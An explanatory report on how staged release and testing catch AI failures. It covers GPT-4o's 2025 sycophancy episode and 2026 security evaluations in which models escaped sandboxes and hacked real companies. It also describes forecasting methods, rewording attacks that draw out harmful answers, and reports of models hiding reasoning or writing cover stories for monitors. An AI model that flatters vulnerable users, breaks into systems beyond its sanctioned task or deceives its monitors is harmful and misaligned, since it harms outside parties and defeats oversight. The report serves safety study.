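In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version showed a common failure called sycophancy, or flattering users. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of memory, recent data and user feedback, each of which had looked beneficial alone. One change added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together probably weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

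| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests | Generally good, but none measured flattery |
| A/B test | The small group of users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |

OpenAI gave its good metrics more weight than its testers' vague unease. The metrics were weaker evidence than they seemed, because user approval was used in both training and evaluating the model, so a model that had learned to please people would score well. The testers' impressions were the only check that didn't depend on a score, and OpenAI later said it should have given them more weight.

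The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. ChatGPT then had about 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The model praised people excessively, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement, and ChatGPT praised their hunger. The Model Spec had a section against sycophancy, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025), but OpenAI had no release test for it.

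By Sunday, monitoring and user feedback had made the problem clear to OpenAI. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation, which reduced the flattery within hours. On Monday it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users had the flattering model for up to five days.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised that behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability could block a release even when the A/B test results look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' impressions and, in some cases, to try new versions on volunteers first. Since it had not announced this update in advance, it promised to announce small updates and list their known limitations.

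Users could correct this fault quickly because it was frequent and easy to see. Even so, some of the people it harmed may have been the least likely to complain, since a person in a crisis may well press thumbs-up on a response that confirms a bad decision.

### Security tests that reached real companies

More testing beforehand can help prevent a bad release, but tests can also do harm. To learn whether a model could help criminals, developers have it attack practice computers. In a common exercise called capture the flag, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. The machines are supposed to sit in a sandbox, an environment with no route to the outside. Developers usually switch off the public product's safeguards to measure what the model itself can do.

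In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of such a sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to their test. They obtained limited private data. An OpenAI team had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, but the warning did not lead to an adequate response. OpenAI's programs for monitoring models' written reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

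The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July and had found three incidents by the next day. Anthropic found a fourth in August while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

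All four happened because a configuration mistake left the tests connected to the internet. Irregular, an outside company that builds security exercises, supplied the tests. The incidents at Meta and Google also came from Irregular's tests. Gold's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* quotes Meta's explanation that the mistake gave its Muse Spark model internet access. The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reports Google's account.

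| Model | Outsiders affected | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research model, with some GPT-5.6 Sol agents | Hugging Face and a customer of the cloud company Modal | Hugging Face reported an intrusion on 16 July 2026, and OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target, which lost user data and records | Anthropic's July review |
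| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that installed harmful code, one of them at a security company | Anthropic's July review |
| Anthropic research model | One unrelated company | Anthropic's July review |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 | Other third parties, in January 2026 | Anthropic's August search |
| Muse Spark | One company | Irregular told the developers in late July |
| Gemini | Three companies, in May 2026 | Irregular told the developers in late July |

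The two companies that Anthropic could reach at first had not noticed the intrusions. This means p in the cost formula was very low, and the January case stayed hidden for about seven months. The incidents were also rare, occurring in six of the 141,006 runs in the first review, or about one in 23,500. A short trial would probably have missed the problem, but developers run these tests many thousands of times.

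In July, Anthropic blamed the incidents mainly on the test environment. Claude had been told that there was no internet access, and in its written reasoning it described the real systems as part of a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdraws much of that defence. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through its run, with stronger hints that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but still took offensive actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had explained away the evidence and pursued its task recklessly, but found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the exercise.

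Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. None of its security exercises had combined mixed signs of whether the setting was real with a task that could not be solved by permitted means. Anthropic has since built a simulation that does. In it, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models are still far from safe to run with an open connection and no safeguards.

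Most of the fixes therefore concern the tests themselves. Anthropic paused its security tests and installed a program that blocks escape attempts, ends the run and alerts a person. It now asks outside testers to verify before each evaluation that the sandbox is closed, to check that each task has a solution, and to monitor runs continuously. Instructions must include "You should not access the internet", because the earlier statement that Claude had no access was false. OpenAI now requires monitoring for every test in which a model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm.

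A closed sandbox would not have prevented every case. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, noticed unusual data leaving its systems. It had deliberately given agents in its tests internet access, and its *Incident Report* says that these agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

A safety test can be more dangerous to outsiders than the product being tested. Anthropic found that the safeguards on its public Fable 5 model would have blocked the company's three main incidents. OpenAI found that its model was over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when run with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions. The companies whose systems the models entered had no part in the tests, and most could not have known they needed protection.

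They also depended on the developers to tell the rest of the world. Anthropic published its first three cases within a week of finding them. Google made sure the three affected companies knew, and says Gemini stopped once it recognised that the companies were real. Kerns (2026), in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*, adds that Gemini reportedly took no information. But The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google saw no need for public disclosure. Google confirmed the events only in September, after The Wall Street Journal reported them.

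Katie Moussouris, whose company helps others manage software flaws, told Osmonbekov that she was taken aback by how long the developers took to notice (*Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit*, 2026). A letter from Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations unacceptable "when the stakes are this high" and asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and a duty to disclose such incidents.

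## Whether staged release can find rare dangerous failures in time

A test of a million queries will almost certainly miss a failure that happens once in a billion queries, but a service that answers a billion queries a day will produce that failure about once a day.

| Failure rate | Chance that a million-query test misses it | Average occurrences in a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 37% | 1,000 |
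| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 99.9% | 1 |

Public use therefore finds rare failures far faster than testing does, as long as someone notices them and the first one does bearable damage.

### Forecasting failures that no test has produced

OpenAI replays past conversations and counts the failures in the sample. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast failures that have not yet appeared. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may get 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Their method uses the chance that a query produces a given behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability, p. Even when a test contains no failures, these probabilities show which queries came closest to producing one.

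1. Draw test queries from the same source as the queries that the model will receive in use.
2. Estimate p for each query.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores: log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = a × ψ + b
5. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n will exceed: forecast score = −(log n + b) / a

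The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the same branch of statistics that can estimate crashes from near misses. Suppose that one test query in 100 has a p above 1 in 10⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p above 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. On a straight line it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in queries:

| Queries | Highest p to expect |
|---|---|
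| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |

A thousand test queries with no harmful answer can thus warn that a hundred thousand will include one that works about once in 60 attempts. The method also forecasts the chance of at least one failure when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

With 100,000 queries that each have a p of 1 in 100,000, this chance is 63%, although no single query is risky.

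Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. Between 100 and 1,000 of these formed the test set, and up to 90,000 others represented public use. To reduce computation, the main experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

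| What they forecast | Average error, line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p | 50-fold | 250-fold |
| Share of queries with p above a set level | 6- to 7-fold | 2,000- to 11,000-fold |
| Chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test queries | 20-fold | 300-fold |

The line was much better than the bell curve, but its average error was still large, at 50-fold. A minority of very bad forecasts caused this, since 72% of the forecasts of the highest p were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% were wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. The line's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than ones that are too high because they make a model look safe.

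In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the keyword. The average forecasting error was only 1.5-fold. They also forecast whether any instruction from a business customer would lead Claude to choose a power-seeking or self-protecting action in multiple-choice questions. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no test instruction had made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful.

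These experiments extended the line by a factor of about a thousand. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion queries in use would extend it by a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to reach that far, but checking this would mean generating millions or billions of queries. The method also assumes that people will ask the same kinds of things in use as in the test, and it can measure the probability of a behaviour only after someone has named it.

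### Later work on the forecasts

If one kind of query is too rare to appear in the test, the line describes only the other kinds. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed how much this can matter. Using real prompts that a public dataset marks as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

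Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train the model until its riskiest queries fall on the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold and made leaks far rarer. An early version made the forecast more accurate partly by making the model worse, raising the highest chance of a leak from 11% to over 50%, so they blocked changes that would raise a query's risk. On the toxic prompts, a gentler form of the training cut the squared error only about threefold. None of the models they trained had more than 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so nobody knows yet whether this works on the largest systems.

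The other weak point was using one fixed sentence to represent all harmful answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured the harmfulness of whole answers, using 313 harmful requests and five small models. When asked once, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 tries per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

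Trying every query 10,000 times is impractical, so Angell and colleagues made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal numbers in a direction associated with harmful answers. They sampled from the unsafe version and used importance sampling to correct for the difference. Importance sampling works better here than on recorded driving because both models' probabilities are known exactly, and it needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than repeatedly sampling the original model. They then used 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the highest risk in the other 70%. The prediction was reliable, but it extended the data only about twofold. The method also needs access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude.

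Schwarzer and Niekum warn that producing severe failures on purpose can itself be dangerous, and the 2026 security tests that reached real companies support this warning. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) proposes a method that samples from the original model, so it needs no unsafe version. The method puts more of its sampling effort into partial answers that look informative about the failure.

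### When correction hides the problem

Forecasts and public use both depend on someone recognising a failure. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth argues that learning from failures is most likely to break down at this step. People are good at trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. He reasons that if this works for advanced AI, humanity probably survives, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails.

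Wentworth's first example is a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop the program from reporting errors, and customers have the same trouble as before. Wentworth thinks that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, has the same effect because people consistently overlook some mistakes and the training favours those mistakes. In one real case, a simulated robot hand learned to hover in front of a ball so that the hand appeared to be holding it.

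Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 harmful answers a week and reviewers recognise 900 of them. Training removes 95% of the kind they recognise and none of the rest:

harmful answers left = 0.05 × 900 + 100 = 145

Harm has fallen by 85%, but reviewers now recognise only 45 of the 145 harmful answers that remain, so the share they notice has dropped from 90% to 31%. If some of the answers that training seemed to remove have only become harder to recognise, harm has fallen by less than 85% and the share reviewers notice is below 31%.

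A critic in the comments objected that Wentworth treats iteration as either working or failing, when a technique can fix many problems and hide a few. In the example above, the critic would point to the 855 harmful answers that training removed, and Wentworth to the 100 that remained. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain, so safety researchers add nothing by working on them. He puts the probability that iteration fails for human-level general AI close to 1. His examples show how iteration could fail but don't support a probability that high.

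Some failures stay hidden because nobody thinks to look. Wentworth imagines asking an AI for a cheap fusion generator and getting one that works, but never asking whether someone could turn it into a bomb. Others take too long to appear. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could have shown what decades of exposure would do to people. A release that goes from 1% of users to all of them within weeks can't reveal harm that slow either.

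### Many copies with the same fault

Suppose 1,000 firms each use a different AI system, and each system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing badly in a given year. About one firm a year has a disaster, and the others can learn from it. Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, with a shared fault that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing in a given year. The average is still one disaster per year, but most centuries have none, and when the fault does appear it hits every firm.

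In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this danger to the computer worms of the 2000s, which spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. They use the comparison to argue against limiting powerful AI to a few companies.

The comparison with 1,000 firms leaves out the main advantage of a shared system. Copies usually encounter a problem at different times, as Waymo's cars did with school buses, so a company that catches the first case can protect the rest. It loses this advantage when a problem reaches every copy at once. The San Francisco blackout affected hundreds of Waymo's cars at the same time, and a faulty update or a published method of attack could do the same to copies of a chatbot. Companies can limit the harm from a faulty update by releasing it in stages, but this doesn't help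 with a blackout or an attack. Shared faults also weaken supervision when a model and the program that checks it have a common origin, as Waymo's driving policy and its Critic do.

### People who search for the flaw

The rates at the start of this section assume that people stumble on failures by chance. Someone who wants a harmful answer will keep trying, and small changes in wording can be enough to get one. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For a request about spreading hostility to foreigners, the chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with one of the rewordings.

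Trying all 25 wordings five times each would take 125 attempts, and the weakest wording alone would succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.81⁵, or 65%. Succeeding with the original wording would take about a million attempts on average. The rate at which ordinary users meet a failure is therefore a poor predictor of how soon a determined attacker will find it. An attacker who succeeds also has no reason to report it.

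Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that developers can solve this inside the model. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a shop or a fraudster. They would rely mainly on email filters, secure browsers and trained staff, and for biological weapons on screening people who order dangerous materials. This makes sense wherever someone has to get past such a defence to cause harm. It also means a company can't judge the danger of a release from the model alone, because the danger depends on how well other people have prepared.

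### Models that behave differently under test

A million clean tests put an upper limit on how often a model misbehaves during testing, but if the model behaves differently when it detects no supervision, the limit doesn't cover that behavior.

OpenAI has mainly responded by reading the reasoning that its models write before they act. Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish this reasoning during training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But OpenAI's tests show that the method is becoming less reliable. Reasoning is now mixed with messages to people and other programs, and the company often has to supervise those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down.

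Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that, according to unnamed sources, the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a cover story for whoever was monitoring them. Outsiders can't check this, though it fits the trend Pachocki describes on the record.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, which no one can do with a human liar, and better AI also helps detect deception. Pachocki also hopes to train monitors that read a network's internal numbers along with its written reasoning. Their main disagreement is whether detection will improve as fast as the ability to deceive. Pachocki is less confident that it will, and expects doubts about monitoring to increasingly hold back progress in AI.

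### What people can learn before the critical case

Some harms are too large to happen even once, because no later repair can undo a catastrophe.

Even if the critical case must go right the first time, trial and error beforehand may still be useful for advanced AI. The first Moon landing had to work on the first attempt, and by then its engineers and crew had learned a great deal from simulators and earlier flights. There may also be a series of increasingly serious cases rather than a single critical one, which would leave some time to learn in between.

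Narayanan and Kapoor expect smaller failures to come before serious ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down long before anyone put a similar system in charge of something important. Self-driving cars developed in stages, which took more than two decades because safety limited how far each round of deployment could go beyond the last.

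The argument holds only if organisations withhold power from a system until its record justifies it, and if good behaviour at low stakes predicts good behaviour at high stakes. The first condition failed in the security tests of 2026, when models not yet available to any customer were already inside other companies' computers. The second would fail if a model concealed its aims.

Researchers can also learn by building a small, safe version of a failure, such as the password game, and trying out remedies on it. Anthropic's simulation of the conditions behind its security incidents served the same purpose. But a remedy that works on a small model may not work on a more capable one, and a bad laboratory result puts less pressure on a company than millions of annoyed users do. OpenAI withdrew its flattering model within days, but it did not respond adequately to the early warning from its security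 tests.

Catastrophic misalignment occurs when an AI system causes a disaster by acting against its makers' and users' intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor call this risk speculative, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle whether it is. In 2026, after they wrote this, several companies' models took harmful actions that nobody had asked for, which makes the risk harder to set aside. But these incidents also support their view that smaller failures come before catastrophic ones, and the companies did learn from them.

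Society can prepare to limit the damage, whichever side is right about the size of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor call this resilience and recommend early warning systems, compulsory reporting of harmful events, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for defenders such as software developers to adopt AI. These measures can reduce harm from a fault that no one predicted. But they take time to put in place, and Pachocki sees only a narrow window to use the best available models to secure critical computer systems.

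### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

If a model seems too dangerous for the public, its developer can keep it for its own staff. By November 2026 employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to do this with all future frontier models, the most capable ones. More than two dozen people familiar with the debate told Mills that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that both companies had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want to stop training new models.

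OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. Anthropic had already delayed the start of a recent model's training to improve security. In his essay, Pachocki commits OpenAI to withholding further scaling "as needed". In his view, the best argument for continuing is that defenders will need powerful, well-behaved AI against dangerous AI from elsewhere.

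Internal use slows down learning from rare failures. Suppose 5,000 employees each give a model 100 tasks a day. They would see a failure that happens once in a billion tasks about every five and a half years, on average. A public service that handles a billion tasks a day would produce it about once a day. Employees may be better at recognising a failure, and a company can record everything they do with the model. But they are a narrow group, and few of them will ask the model for help in a personal crisis or try to commit fraud with it, so they are unlikely to find the failures that appear in those conversations.

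Keeping a model inside a company reduces some risks to outsiders but not others. Unless someone steals it, the model can't flatter users on a large scale or help a stranger plan a crime. It can still break out, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it entered Hugging Face's systems. It may also help build its successor and pass on a fault that nobody has found. Outsiders also have less chance to prepare, because independent researchers can't study the model and defenders can't use it to search their own systems for vulnerabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that policies restricting advanced AI to a few companies would leave only those companies' staff with the deep access that safety research needs.

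Mills reports a compromise in which customers benefit from the model through specialised products, in science or mathematics for example, without getting the model itself. This would bring back some variety of use while limiting what any user could make the model do. It would do little about a model that escapes from the company's own tests.

### Which failures staged release can find

Staged release works best for failures that are visible, reversible and small. The table sorts the main failure types discussed here by those three properties.

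| Failure | Visible? | Reversible? | Size of one event | What staged release can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and obvious mistakes | Yes, within days | Mostly | Small | Find and correct them |
| Encouraging someone in a crisis | Seldom reported | Often not | One person or a few | Find it, probably after someone has come to harm |
| An agent breaking into other systems | Only if someone checks the logs | Partly | A few organisations so far | Find it early, if the agent has little access and close monitoring |
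| A flaw that criminals look for | They conceal it | Depends on the crime | Possibly very large | Find some cases, with help from expert testers |
| Slow harm, as with leaded petrol | Not for years | Hardly | Small at first, large in total | Very little, because the stages are too short |
| A fault that strikes all copies at once | Not beforehand | Sometimes | Large | Help with faulty updates, but not with a shared trigger |
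| Misbehaviour that a capable model conceals | No | Perhaps not | No known limit | Give false reassurance |

A company can move some failures into a safer row. Backups make a deleted database recoverable, good logs make a break-in visible, and an agent without internet access can do less damage. These measures help least with the last row, because a model that can hide its intentions may also find ways around the logs and limits. For failures in that row, a company needs evidence about how the model will behave when it believes nobody is watching, and needs it before giving the model more power, including inside the company. Pachocki believes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer.
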